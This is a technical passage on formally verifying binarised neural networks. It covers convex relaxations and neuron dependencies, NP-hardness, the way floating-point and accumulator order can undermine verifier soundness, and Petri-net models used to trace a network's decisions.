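s ≥ −n(1 − d), s ≤ −2 + (n + 2)d.

The constraints require s ≥ 0 when d = 1 and s ≤ −2 when d = 0. If d can take fractional values and h = 2d − 1, they describe exactly the convex hull over the attainable values of s.

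In 2021, Han and Gómez derived the convex hull of a single neuron without a bias in terms of all its inputs rather than just their sum. Kim and Luedtke extended the result to any integer bias. In the XOR network, the inequalities for this hull include h1 ≥ −x1 and h2 ≥ x1, which again add up to h1 + h2 ≥ 0. These two inequalities are equivalent to the clauses "h1 or x1" and "h2 or not x1".

A wide neuron has exponentially many such inequalities, so a solver adds only those that its current solution violates. The inequalities don't tighten the bound for the two wide neurons above, which is still 1.92 for n = 100, because even the full hulls allow all the inputs to be 0 on average while both outputs are close to −1.

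The dependency concerns two neurons, and a relaxation can capture it by treating them together. Lubczyk and Neto studied the convex hull of a pair of neurons in 2024. Kim and Luedtke use a simpler method that works through the network one layer at a time:

1. They check whether any neuron in the layer has the same output for every permitted input, and fix its value if so.
2. For two neurons that remain open, they suppose that one outputs −1 and solve a small integer program to see whether the other can also output −1. They check the other three combinations of values in the same way.
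3. If a combination is impossible, they add an inequality that excludes it, such as h1 + h2 ≥ 0.
4. They use the fixed values and inequalities from this layer when they examine the next one.

The small programs are much easier to solve than the whole problem because they cover only one layer and need no switches. They may miss a dependency, since they start from an over-approximation of the previous layer, but every inequality they add is sound and expresses a value dependency between two hidden neurons. For the two wide neurons with opposite weights, the method immediately finds that if one sum is at most −2, the other is at least 2.

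Kim and Luedtke tested this on nine classifiers for handwritten digits, with two to four hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons. Each problem had a one-hour time limit. The table covers 445 problems. Its times and node counts are geometric means, which include the time and nodes used on problems that reached the limit.

| Constraints added to the basic formulation | Solved | Verification time | Nodes in the search tree |
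|---|---|---|---|
| None | 376 | 211.7 s | 9,228 |
| Single-neuron hulls | 370 | 258.9 s | 9,501 |
| Fixed neurons | 388 | 40.6 s | 78 |
| Fixed neurons and pairs | 431 | 25.5 s | 7 |

The single-neuron hulls made the solver slightly slower and hardly changed the bounds, as the calculation above suggests for wide neurons. In a separate experiment on the networks Han and Gómez used, the hulls tightened the bounds modestly but did not make verification faster.

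The pairs had the largest effect in deep networks. In the largest network, with four hidden layers and 1,100 hidden neurons, Kim and Luedtke measured the gap between the relaxation's bound and the best solution found, as a percentage of the largest score difference the output layer could produce. The gap was 180% with the basic formulation, 109% after fixing neurons, and 14% after also adding pairs. The pairs made little difference to the time for the three networks with two hidden layers.

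The search for pairs of dependent neurons excluded the first hidden layer. An attacker who may change only a few of the 784 pixels can usually push two neurons there to their limits at the same time, each in either direction, so few combinations of their outputs are impossible. Dependencies become more common in later layers, where the neurons share a limited set of possible inputs.

The Newcastle claim about convex relaxation therefore holds for value dependency under some relaxations but not others. A relaxation that treats each neuron separately loses most dependencies between wide neurons. A relaxation that includes inequalities for pairs of neurons can keep the dependencies between two neurons, but may still miss a dependency that involves three or more.

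These methods still handle only small networks and certify only small changes. For the largest network, the average certified change was 3.88, compared with 2.17 for the basic formulation. A change of 1 turns one pixel from black to white or spreads the same total over several pixels. Each average covers only ten images.

### How hard the problem is

The difficulty is unlikely to disappear with better software. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes a BNN output +1. To show that it is as hard as any problem in NP, they turn an arbitrary Boolean formula into a BNN:

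- "Not x" becomes Sign(−x).
- A clause with three literals becomes Sign(x1 + x2 + x3 + 2), which is −1 only if all three are −1.
- The "and" of m clauses becomes Sign(C1 + … + Cm − (m − 1)), which is +1 only if every clause is +1.

Some input makes the network output +1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network is about as large as the formula, so a fast method for verifying BNNs would also solve SAT quickly. The construction leaves out connections a neuron doesn't need, which corresponds to allowing weights of 0. Verifying BNNs is therefore in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks, and replacing real numbers with bits doesn't make the worst case easy.

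Goyal and Dutta then consider an image partly covered by a rectangle. If each covered pixel can have its own value, deciding whether the rectangle can change the label is again NP-complete. If all the covered pixels have the same value c, the problem is easy.

The reason is a strong value dependency. For a fixed position of the rectangle, the pre-activation of each first-layer neuron changes linearly with c, so it crosses 0 at most once. The N neurons in the first layer therefore switch at no more than N values of c in total. Between neighbouring switching points, the first layer's outputs are constant, and so are those of the rest of the network. The first layer has at most 2N + 1 combinations of outputs instead of 2^N, and a verifier can try them all.

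The test set should contain every switching point and one value in each gap. Goyal and Dutta's test set contains only the switching points and one value below the lowest, so it can miss a change of label. Because Sign(0) = +1, a neuron whose sum falls as c rises still outputs +1 at its switching point and changes only after it. The correction at most doubles the number of tests, so their theorem still holds. For a greyscale image with 8-bit pixels, one could also try all 256 values.

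### The traffic-sign benchmark

The traffic-sign networks in the annual competition are a harder test than the digit classifiers. The three networks in the 2025 edition had between 905,120 and 1,775,264 parameters, about one and a half to three times as many as Kim and Luedtke's largest network. These counts understate the difference because the traffic-sign networks are convolutional. They apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so they have far more neurons than a fully connected network with as many parameters. Their inputs are colour images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels, or up to 12,288 values.

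The benchmark has 45 robustness properties. For each network, its designers picked three test images at random and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. The time limit was 480 seconds per property, much less than the hour that Kim and Luedtke allowed.

Fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include the benchmark in the regular track, so it counted only towards the extended track. In the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, only the α,β-CROWN and PyRAT teams said they took part in every benchmark. Both tools are general-purpose verifiers based on over-approximation and splitting, and PyRAT's developers claim completeness only for ReLU networks. No SAT-based or integer-programming tools for BNNs entered the competition, so the results don't show whether such tools would do better on networks of this size.

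## When the order of operations changes the output

A verifier's formula describes a neuron's weighted sum with one equation, s = w1x1 + … + wnxn, which does not specify the order in which the computer adds the products. In exact arithmetic, the order doesn't affect the sum. But a computer that rounds or clips after each addition can get different sums in different orders, which can change the network's answer. Ignoring order can therefore make a verdict wrong, which is worse than leaving out information about how the network reached its output.

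### Why floating-point sums depend on order

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent that sets its scale. The common 32-bit format has 24 significant bits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but only the even ones from there to twice that value. The number 16,777,217 lies halfway between two neighbours, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 16,777,216. As a result,

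(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0,

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A neuron that outputs +1 when this sum is at least 1/2, and −1 otherwise, outputs −1 with the first order and +1 with the second. The 64-bit format has 53 significant bits, so the sum is 1 in either order.

Programmers rarely choose the order. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units and combines their results, and the split can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations, lists rounding in reordered sums and variations in scheduling among the reasons deployed networks do not always reproduce the same output.

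### Early counterexamples

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's results. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and colour photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. For each of 32 test images per dataset, they darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and made tiny random adjustments to it until the running network gave a wrong answer.

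They repeated this for five of the ways the PyTorch library can compute a convolution, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. The search found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on digits and 66 on photographs. One fast algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of them. The experiment shows that a proof about a network's weights may fail for a particular program that runs the network, but it does not isolate the effect of order, because MIPVerify's own solver also rounds.

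The darkened images were deliberately close to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds happened to keep it from wrongly certifying any of them. Looser bounds don't guarantee this, because Jia and Rinard also constructed a network that CROWN declared robust and for which they found counterexamples in all five implementations.

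### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it proves holds for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if every property it proves holds for all outputs the network can produce in its deployment environment. That environment includes the number format, the rounding rule and every order of operations that the hardware and software might use. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic gives only theoretical soundness, unless the deployed network also computes exactly.

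Interval arithmetic is theoretically sound if it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but its bounds can still exclude the output of a computer that adds in a different order. Suppose it uses 32-bit floating-point numbers to add 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right. Every step is exact, so both bounds are 16,777,218. A computer that starts with the large number rounds away each 1 in turn and returns 16,777,216, which is outside the bounds.

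The network's computed output stays within the verifier's bounds if the verifier follows the network's own order of operations and number format. At each addition, the lower bound is rounded down and the upper bound is rounded up, so the network's rounded value stays between them. Szász and colleagues proved this, and also that the guarantee fails in general when the order is unknown or varies. The same applies to CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotope methods, because they all add numbers in some order.

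To test existing tools, the researchers took a digit classifier trained by Wong and Kolter and added hidden parts that detect the precision or the order of the arithmetic. With the same weights and test images, the altered networks classify 98.11% of the images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. The researchers ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, one for each combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes (the number of images processed together). For one network, increasing the batch from 1 image to 10 on the same graphics processor and library raised the accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

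They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 images each. A configuration passed if it never certified an image that the hidden part could affect.

| What the hidden part detects | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 of 2 precisions | 0 of 10 |
| Order, first network | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, second network | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
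| Order, third network | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers included MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, which is part of α,β-CROWN. The second network gives the clearest evidence about order, because six configurations certified images that the network misclassifies in an environment the researchers ran. The four that passed were DeepPoly, the zonotope verifier DeepZ, and two tools built on them. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because wider intervals or a different order of addition may have covered the bad output by accident. The third network is weaker evidence because no tested environment triggered it. The researchers still count it as a failure because nobody can easily list all the orders a complex system might use.

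Practical soundness may also take much more computing time. If the order is not fixed, a verifier that relies on interval arithmetic must find the orders that give the smallest and largest results, and sorting the numbers does not find them. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic, adding 16,777,216 and three copies of 1.25 gives 16,777,222 from largest to smallest and 16,777,220 from smallest to largest. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard. They cite a proof for a similar problem but have not proved it for this one.

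Even if they are right, any bounds that enclose the exact extremes are sound, so a verifier does not need the extremes themselves. A standard result gives such bounds with little computation.

### Error bounds that hold for every order

Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers. If a computer adds n products and nothing overflows, the result differs from the exact sum by at most

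((1 + u)^n − 1) · (|w1x1| + … + |wnxn|),

plus a tiny term for numbers close to 0. The bound holds whatever the order of the additions. For 784 products, the first factor is about 0.00005. In the example 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, the bound allows an error of about 6, which covers both possible results. It is loose here because the large numbers cancel in the sum but not in the sum of absolute values.

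In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) builds a verifier on this bound. It starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the winning label's lead over another label can change per unit of change in the input. In exact arithmetic, an input is robust to changes of size ε if its lead over every other label is more than L·ε. Murray's check also subtracts two bounds on the rounding error from the lead, one for the original input and one for every changed input. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but only for products added one after another. The claim that the theory covers other orders depends on the standard result.

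The table shows the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. It compares Murray's method with a version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding.

| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
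| Clothing | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Colour photographs | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The measurements come from running the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, which allows tighter error bounds. DeepPoly had to cover smaller input sets, so it is fairest to compare each method's 32-bit result with its own result in exact arithmetic. DeepPoly's 32-bit figures are also too favorable, because this version undercounts some of the rounding. Both methods kept all their proofs with 64-bit numbers but could prove nothing with 16-bit numbers.

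For ordinarily trained networks, the practical risk appears small. Murray searched for errors in an earlier certifier that assumes the network runs in exact arithmetic. At the usual sizes of input change, he found no image that refuted a certificate for any of three ordinary networks. Murray then altered the networks so that rounding errors grew about a million times while the exact outputs hardly changed. The same search refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for digits, 2.5% of those for clothing and 7.9% of those for photographs. The new method certifies nothing for these altered networks, so it avoids the false proofs but can't verify the safe images.

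According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and CORA all assume exact arithmetic. Murray describes DeepPoly and DeepZ as sound for floating-point execution, which seems to contradict the experiments by Szász and colleagues. The likely explanation is that these two tools account for rounding at a given precision and in their own order of operations, but not in every order a deployed system might use.

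Another option is to verify the source code that runs the network, as Sena and colleagues do. The code can specify the order of every addition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), by Manino and colleagues, tests eight software verifiers on 912 problems. Without extra models of library functions, ESBMC solved 162 problems with no wrong verdicts and ran out of time or memory on the rest. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts but also 121 wrong ones. These tools account for the order of additions, but only for small networks, and a proof for one order doesn't cover a machine that uses another.

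### Integer sums that wrap or saturate

Integer addition involves no rounding, but an accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, can overflow. A signed 8-bit accumulator holds values from −128 to 127. Hardware that wraps around continues from −128 after passing 127, while hardware that saturates stays at 127. The two behave differently when they add 100, 100 and −100:

| | (100 + 100) − 100 | 100 + (100 − 100) |
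|---|---|---|
| Wraparound | −56 − 100 = 100 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Saturation | 127 − 100 = 27 | 100 + 0 = 100 |

Wraparound is addition modulo 256, which gives the same result in every order. The intermediate value of −56 is wrong, but the error disappears because the final sum fits in the register. If it did not, the result would be wrong by the same amount in every order. Saturation discards the excess, and later additions cannot recover it, so a neuron with a threshold of 50 outputs −1 in one order and +1 in the other.

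This is called transient overflow, because a partial sum leaves the range even though the final sum is inside it. A formula that clips only the final sum misses the overflow and gives 100 for both orders. In *A2Q*, Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig (2023) warn that saturation can cause unpredictable errors on processors that reorder operations for speed. They demonstrate the effect by shuffling the additions in a small digit classifier.

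How often accumulators overflow depends on the design. *Fixed-point quantization aware training for on-device keyword-spotting* (2023) reports that a 16-bit accumulator can saturate after two products of 8-bit numbers, and that saturation in 0.1% of cases reduced the keyword detection score by about 30%. In a 6-bit model, saturation corrupted 4,858 of 13,411 activations, but emptying the accumulator after every 64 products prevented all the errors. *High Throughput Matrix-Matrix Multiplication between Asymmetric Bit-Width Operands* (2020) reports that 16-bit accumulators in an image classifier with 4-bit weights overflowed only in the largest layers, where each accumulator added more than 2,000 products.

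Some designers choose the order to prevent transient overflow. In *PQS (Prune, Quantize, and Sort)*, Natesh and Kung (2025) add the products from small to large so that a narrower accumulator is enough. Their *Alternating Greedy Schedules* (2025) presents another scheduling algorithm for the same purpose. Sorting complicates verification because the size of each product, and therefore the order of the additions, depends on the input.

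A bit-vector solver can handle saturation if the order of additions is known, but the formula has to clip after every addition, in the same order as the hardware. This rules out the rearranged sums that made the method of Giacobbe and colleagues so much faster, because rearranging them could change the result. If parallel hardware has no fixed schedule, a proof for one order is not enough. Checking each order separately is impractical, since even 20 products can be added one after another in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

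### When a verifier can ignore order

It is much easier to rule out overflow altogether. Colbert and colleagues give a condition for a signed accumulator with P bits. If every permitted input satisfies

|w1x1| + … + |wnxn| ≤ 2^(P−1) − 1,

every partial sum fits in the accumulator, whatever the order. The final sum is then exact, and a verifier can treat it as a single equation. Colbert and colleagues train networks to satisfy this condition. Compared with designs that use 32-bit accumulators, theirs needed up to 2.3 times fewer hardware resources and kept 99.2% of the accuracy of the floating-point network.

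For a binarised neuron, every product is +1 or −1, so the left-hand side is n. An 8-bit accumulator is enough for 127 inputs and a 16-bit one for 32,767. If the neuron also has an integer bias, its absolute value counts towards the limit. The XOR network needs 3 bits. Simulating a BNN with 32-bit floating-point numbers is also safe for up to 2^24 inputs per neuron, because every partial sum is a whole number that the format represents exactly.

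Hardware that counts matching bits gives the same result in every order, even if the counter saturates, because it only adds 0 or 1 and the count never decreases. A counter that saturates at 127 returns the true count or 127, whichever is smaller, so it would give the wrong answer for a neuron that needs 128 matches.

The order of operations therefore cannot change the output of a strictly binarised network during inference if its accumulators are wide enough, so a verifier can ignore order when it checks input-output properties. Order can matter in a network that is only mostly binary if some layers, such as the first, add real-valued products in floating-point arithmetic. A different order of addition can then push a sum across a nearby threshold and flip the bit that the next layer receives.

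## Petri-net models of a binarised network

A verifier can ignore the order of operations when it checks a BNN's outputs, but an engineer who wants to know how the network reached a particular output may need to see the steps. To explain why they translate a BNN into a Petri net, Chan and colleagues use the example of a car's drivable-road classifier that gives an unexpected answer. The engineer has to find the inputs and internal computations that led to that answer, then judge whether the model has a systematic flaw or the case is a one-off.

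### Places, tokens and transitions

A Petri net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as squares. Arrows lead from places to transitions and from transitions to places. Places can hold tokens, and the distribution of tokens over the places, called the marking, describes the current state of the net.

A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of these places and adds one to each place that the transition's own arrows lead to. Let W(p, t) be 1 if an arrow leads from place p to transition t and 0 if not, and let W(t, p) do the same for arrows in the other direction. Firing t then changes the marking M to M′, where

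M′(p) = M(p) − W(p, t) + W(t, p)

for every place p. Some connections are read arcs, which require a token but leave it where it is.

A net is 1-safe if no place can ever hold more than one token. Each place then corresponds to a statement that is either true or false, such as "neuron 1 has activation +1". This suits a binarised network, and both Newcastle papers use 1-safe nets.

Two transitions are concurrent if both can fire and neither takes a token that the other needs. They may fire in either order or together. If they need the same token, they are in conflict, and firing one prevents the other. Chan and colleagues prefer Petri nets to ordinary combinations of automata partly because the latter typically represent concurrent steps by listing their possible orders, whereas a Petri net shows directly that the steps are independent. A firing sequence loses some of this information because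 it puts all the transitions of a run in a single order, including those that could have fired in a different order.

### From a neuron to a net

Neuron 1 of the XOR network has input weights −1 and +1. Each input has two places, one for −1 and one for +1, and a part of the net called the loader puts a token in one of them. During verification, the loader may put the token in either place, so the analysis covers every combination of input values. Each neuron gets its own copy of the input tokens, so the neurons do not compete for them, and none can start before all inputs have a value.

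The neuron itself consists of three kinds of segment:

1. **Multiply.** For each input there are four transitions, one for each combination of input and weight. Each leads to a place for the product, +1 or −1. A token marks the value of the weight, and the transitions check it through read arcs. Since the weight is fixed, only two of the four transitions can ever fire.
2. **Sum.** Two products can add up to −2, 0 or +2, and each total has its own place. There is one transition for each of the four combinations of products, and two of these lead to 0.
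3. **Sign.** One transition leads from −2 to −1. Two others lead from 0 and from +2 to +1.

Another multiply segment then applies the output weight. The output neuron adds the results from both hidden neurons and applies Sign in the same way.

The Petri net's designers compute every possible result in advance and give each one a place, so the net does no arithmetic while it runs. Chan and colleagues therefore limit the method to networks whose quantities take discrete values, which means BNNs and possibly networks with a few bits per number.

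The complete net for the XOR network has 66 places and 60 transitions. Chan and colleagues built it in Workcraft, a program for drawing, simulating and checking such models, and ran it on all four inputs. Its predictions matched those of an ordinary implementation. Because one run per input tests only one order of the concurrent steps, they then used MPSAT, a verification tool in Workcraft, to prove that no reachable marking combines an input with the wrong prediction. A net that never finished would also pass this check, so they confirmed that the correct prediction is reachable for each input. Each check took less than 0.1 seconds.

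This proves that the net and the network compute the same function, but only for this one network. A general guarantee would need a theorem about the translation. Chan and colleagues leave that theorem for future work, and expect the points where concurrent segments join to be a main difficulty in proving it. The paper's formal definition of Sign mistakenly gives −1 at 0, whereas the net and the worked example use +1.

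### Tracing a changed prediction

The XOR network predicts −1 for the input (−1, −1), but +1 if x2 changes to +1. To find out why, Chan and colleagues compared the firing sequences of the two runs. They used MPSAT to find the second sequence by searching for a marking with the changed input and the opposite prediction. The table gives the result for each of the 12 transitions they compared.

| Part | Step | Input (−1, −1) | Input (−1, +1) |
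|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | x1 times its weight | +1 | +1 |
| | x2 times its weight | −1 | +1 |
| | Sum | 0 | +2 |
| | Sign | +1 | +1 |
| | Activation times output weight | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | x1 times its weight | −1 | −1 |
| | x2 times its weight | +1 | −1 |
| | Sum | 0 | −2 |
| | Sign | +1 | −1 |
| | Activation times output weight | −1 | +1 |
| Output | Sum (Z) | −2 | 0 |
| | Sign (the prediction) | −1 | +1 |

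The change in x2 reaches both hidden neurons. In neuron 1, the sum rises from 0 to +2, so a different Sign transition fires but produces the same activation. In neuron 2, the sum falls from 0 to −2 and the activation flips to −1. This moves Z from −2 to 0, and since Sign(0) = +1, the prediction flips.

Chan and colleagues conclude that, at this input, the prediction is sensitive to x2 only through the threshold of neuron 2. They are right because neuron 1 passes the same value to the output in both runs. But they needed to compare the runs to reach this conclusion, since a single firing sequence gives only the order of the steps and the tokens each one used. If several neurons had flipped at once, even two runs might not have been enough to tell which flips mattered.

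### Adding training to the model

The earlier net, by Tarraf and colleagues, models both training and inference for a network of the same shape. It has 8,243 places, 12,598 transitions and 71,370 arcs, for a total of 92,211 elements. It has more than 100 times as many places and 200 times as many transitions as the inference net.

A BNN usually isn't binary during training. Each weight goes through many small changes, which a single bit cannot record, so the training program keeps a real-valued copy of every weight and applies Sign to it before each prediction. Tarraf and colleagues represent these copies as 32-bit floating-point numbers, with two Petri-net places for each bit.

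After each prediction, the net computes the hinge loss,

L = max(0, 1 − t·Z),

where t is the correct answer, +1 or −1. The loss is 0 if Z has the right sign, 1 if Z = 0, and 3 if Z has the wrong sign. Training then needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, but Sign is flat everywhere except at its jump. The usual solution, called the straight-through estimator, is to pretend that Sign has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere. The net finally multiplies the result by a learning rate and subtracts it from the real-valued weight.

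This last subtraction takes up most of the model. The net has to carry it out bit by bit:

- It compares the two numbers, starting with the most significant bit, to find the sign of the result.
- It shifts their digits one place at a time until the exponents agree.
- It adds or subtracts the digits, passing a carry from each position to the next.
- It shifts the result back into standard form and computes the new exponent.

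Tarraf and colleagues restrict the weights to values between −2 and 2 to keep the subtraction manageable. It is still large compared with other parts of the model, as the table shows.

| Segment | Places | Transitions | Arcs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Multiplication of an input by a weight | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Storing and binarising one weight | 67 | 95 | 532 |
| Straight-through estimator | 3 | 31 | 476 |
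| Updating one weight | 1,256 | 1,912 | 10,642 |

The network has six weights, and the six update segments contain 82,860 elements, about 90% of the Petri net's elements. Most of the Petri net's size therefore comes from floating-point arithmetic in training rather than from the BNN's binary operations.

### Where the training run diverges

Tarraf and colleagues report that the net passes all their checks. It is 1-safe and free of deadlock, so it never reaches a marking where no transition can fire. They checked the order of the main steps by simulation, so the ordering result covers only the runs they simulated.

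The researchers then trained the Petri net and an ordinary BNN for 100 epochs, each of which is one pass through the four inputs. Workcraft randomly generated the starting weights and learning rate, and the researchers gave the same values to the ordinary network. The two average losses started at the same level and moved together until around epoch 3. From epoch 15 the Petri net's loss gradually rose towards that of the ordinary network, but after 100 epochs it was still about 10% lower.

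The researchers take this to mean that inference was correct at the start and that the discrepancy comes from the weight updates. This is plausible because the two runs agree until training has changed the weights a few times. But the researchers do not trace the discrepancy to a particular step, although their model included an instrument that recorded every bit of the weights. One possible cause is a difference in rounding. The net discards digits that it has shifted too far, and a tiny error is enough to flip a binary weight if its real-valued copy is close to 0.

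The Petri net was meant to reproduce the ordinary network, so its lower loss is not an advantage. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean better predictions. The XOR network in the table above gets all four inputs right, but its average loss is 1/2 because Z = 0 for two of them.

Even if a net is 1-safe and free of deadlock, its arithmetic can still be wrong. The November paper therefore compares predictions on every possible input, which is feasible because it covers only inference in a tiny network. It lists training as future work and says that changing weights would require the net itself to change, although the February model had handled changing weights in a fixed net by storing them as tokens.

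### How large the models become

Tarraf and colleagues also estimated the size of their training model for larger networks. For the MNIST handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, they considered three designs:

| Hidden layers | Estimated places, transitions and arcs |
|---|---|
| One, with 128 neurons | 2.3 billion |
| One, with 256 neurons | 4.7 billion |
| Two, with 256 and 128 neurons | 5.4 billion |

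The three published totals for larger networks are estimates scaled up from the small model, and the nets themselves were not built. Dividing the small model's 92,211 elements by its four input-to-hidden connections gives about 23,053, and each total equals this figure times the number of weights in the larger network. But the small network has six weights, including the two that lead to the output. Dividing by six gives 15,369 elements per weight and lowers all three estimates by a third, to between 1.6 and 3.6 billion.

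In Tarraf and colleagues' estimates, the size of the net is proportional to the number of weights, so doubling the hidden layer from 128 to 256 neurons doubles the total, although they call this growth a combinatorial explosion. The estimates leave out the faster growth that occurs because a neuron with more inputs has more possible sums and needs a place for each. The effect depends on the design of the sum segment. With one transition for every combination of 784 products, each neuron would need 2^784 transitions. If the net instead adds the products one at a time, it needs only about 615,000 transitions per neuron, or 79 million for a hidden layer of 128.

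An inference-only net of the second kind would be large but far smaller than the training model, so the table's figures in the billions are much too high for a trained network with fixed weights.

### Building nets automatically

Nobody could draw a net with millions of transitions by hand, so practical use depends on constructing it automatically. The Newcastle group's best evidence for automatic construction comes from the Tsetlin machine, another kind of learning system. *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* (2025) explains that a Tsetlin machine uses teams of simple automata to build patterns in propositional logic and learns without floating-point calculation. A Petri net of its training therefore avoids the arithmetic that makes up 90% of the BNN model.

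The group first modelled a single automaton with six states and two possible actions. *Self-timed Reinforcement Learning using Tsetlin Machine* (Wheeldon, Yakovlev and Shafik, 2021) specifies its circuit as a signal transition graph, a type of Petri net whose transitions represent changes in electrical signals. Workcraft confirmed that the graph met the conditions for a hazard-free circuit. *Design of Event-Driven Tsetlin Machines Using Safe Petri Nets* (Chan, Wheeldon and colleagues, 2024) later modelled the complete behaviour of a Tsetlin machine, including learning, and measured its accuracy over multiple epochs.

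ANIMATE, a framework that constructs such nets automatically, followed in 2026 and is listed as a regular paper in Petri Nets 2026's *Accepted Papers*. Chan and colleagues say it showed that automated construction can scale to high-dimensional datasets, but they give no model sizes or running times. The result concerns Tsetlin machines, though it makes automatic construction for BNNs more plausible, since a program could copy the same few segments for every neuron. Both BNN papers still list automating it as future work.

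### The cost of exploring the states

Even if a program can build the net, analysing it may be too slow. Chan and colleagues identify the bottleneck as reachability analysis, the search through the markings a net can reach. They warn that the number of reachable markings can grow much faster than the net.

In the XOR network, for example, each hidden neuron can be at one of seven stages for a fixed input: no product ready, only the first, only the second, both, the sum ready, the activation ready, or the result multiplied by the output weight. The neurons work independently, so two of them have 7 × 7 = 49 combinations of stages. Ten such neurons would have 7^10, or about 282 million, although the hidden layer's part of the net would be only five times as large. The number of firing sequences also grows quickly. In the original two-neuron network, the ten hidden-neuron steps can occur in 1,008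 different orders, all with the same result.

MPSAT avoids listing all these orders by using a SAT solver to search an unfolding, a representation of the net that records which steps depend on which and leaves independent steps unordered. But an unfolding doesn't remove the choices in the input, so a query about all digit images with 784 black-or-white pixels still has to account for 2^784 possible values. The check times of under 0.1 seconds come from a network with four inputs in total, so they are little evidence of how long checks would take on larger networks.

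Following a single known input is much easier, because the net only has to run once. For the digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, one run involves about 100,000 multiplications in the hidden layer and nearly as many additions. A computer can simulate that run without exploring any other markings. Plain simulation could also have produced the two XOR runs, since both inputs were known in advance.

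The result is hard to read in this case. In the XOR example, 9 of the 12 transitions differ between the two runs, although only one hidden activation changes. In the digit classifier, flipping one pixel changes a product in each of the 128 hidden neurons and many of the sums that follow. An engineer would need a program to pick out the few neurons whose activations flip. Chan and colleagues compared the runs by hand and list automating the comparison as future work, along with supporting convolutional networks and locating where two trained BNNs diverge.

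The net can express input-output properties as reachability queries, but Chan and colleagues leave large checks of this kind to dedicated verifiers. In their view, the net contributes the firing sequence, which an engineer can use to trace an unexpected decision to a neuron after a verifier or a test has found the decision.

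## What constraint solvers can reveal about internal dependencies

Chan and colleagues argue that a firing sequence shows the path by which a changed input alters the output, whereas a constraint solver would report only that the output differs, giving "just an assignment of input values". But a solver's assignment also includes the values of the hidden neurons, so it describes a complete run.

### Rebuilding the trace from an assignment

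For the input (−1, +1), the XOR network's assignment is s1 = +2, h1 = +1, s2 = −2, h2 = −1, z = 0 and y = +1. The weights are constants and the wiring determines which values each step uses, so the assignment is enough to work out all 12 transitions in the Petri-net comparison. Comparing the assignments for (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) gives the same differences as comparing their firing sequences.

The wiring determines part of the order that the firing sequence adds. The rest is arbitrary, because all 1,008 possible orders of the hidden-neuron steps give the same result.

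Chan and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that activation values show what each neuron returned, but point out that a firing sequence also makes the dependency between steps explicit. This is convenient because an assignment doesn't include the wiring, which the engineer has to supply. A Petri net can also represent faults that a formula about values leaves out, such as a step that waits forever for a missing token. However, none of this shows that a verifier cannot reveal how a decision arises.

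The solver isn't the obstacle either, since MPSAT, the tool that produced the second XOR trace, uses a SAT solver to search an unfolding of the net. Chan and colleagues cite a 2004 paper co-written by Yakovlev, of the Newcastle group, for this tool. A verifier differs from MPSAT in its model, because its formula usually describes the values of a function rather than the steps of a process.

### From one run to all inputs

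Chan and colleagues conclude that, for one input, the prediction is sensitive to x2 only through neuron 2. To test whether this holds for every input, we can put two copies of the XOR network into one formula, with the same x1 and opposite values of x2, and check whether the outputs can differ while neuron 2 has the same activation in both copies. They can when x1 = +1, because changing x2 then flips neuron 1 and leaves neuron 2 at +1. Which neuron carries the change therefore depends on x1.

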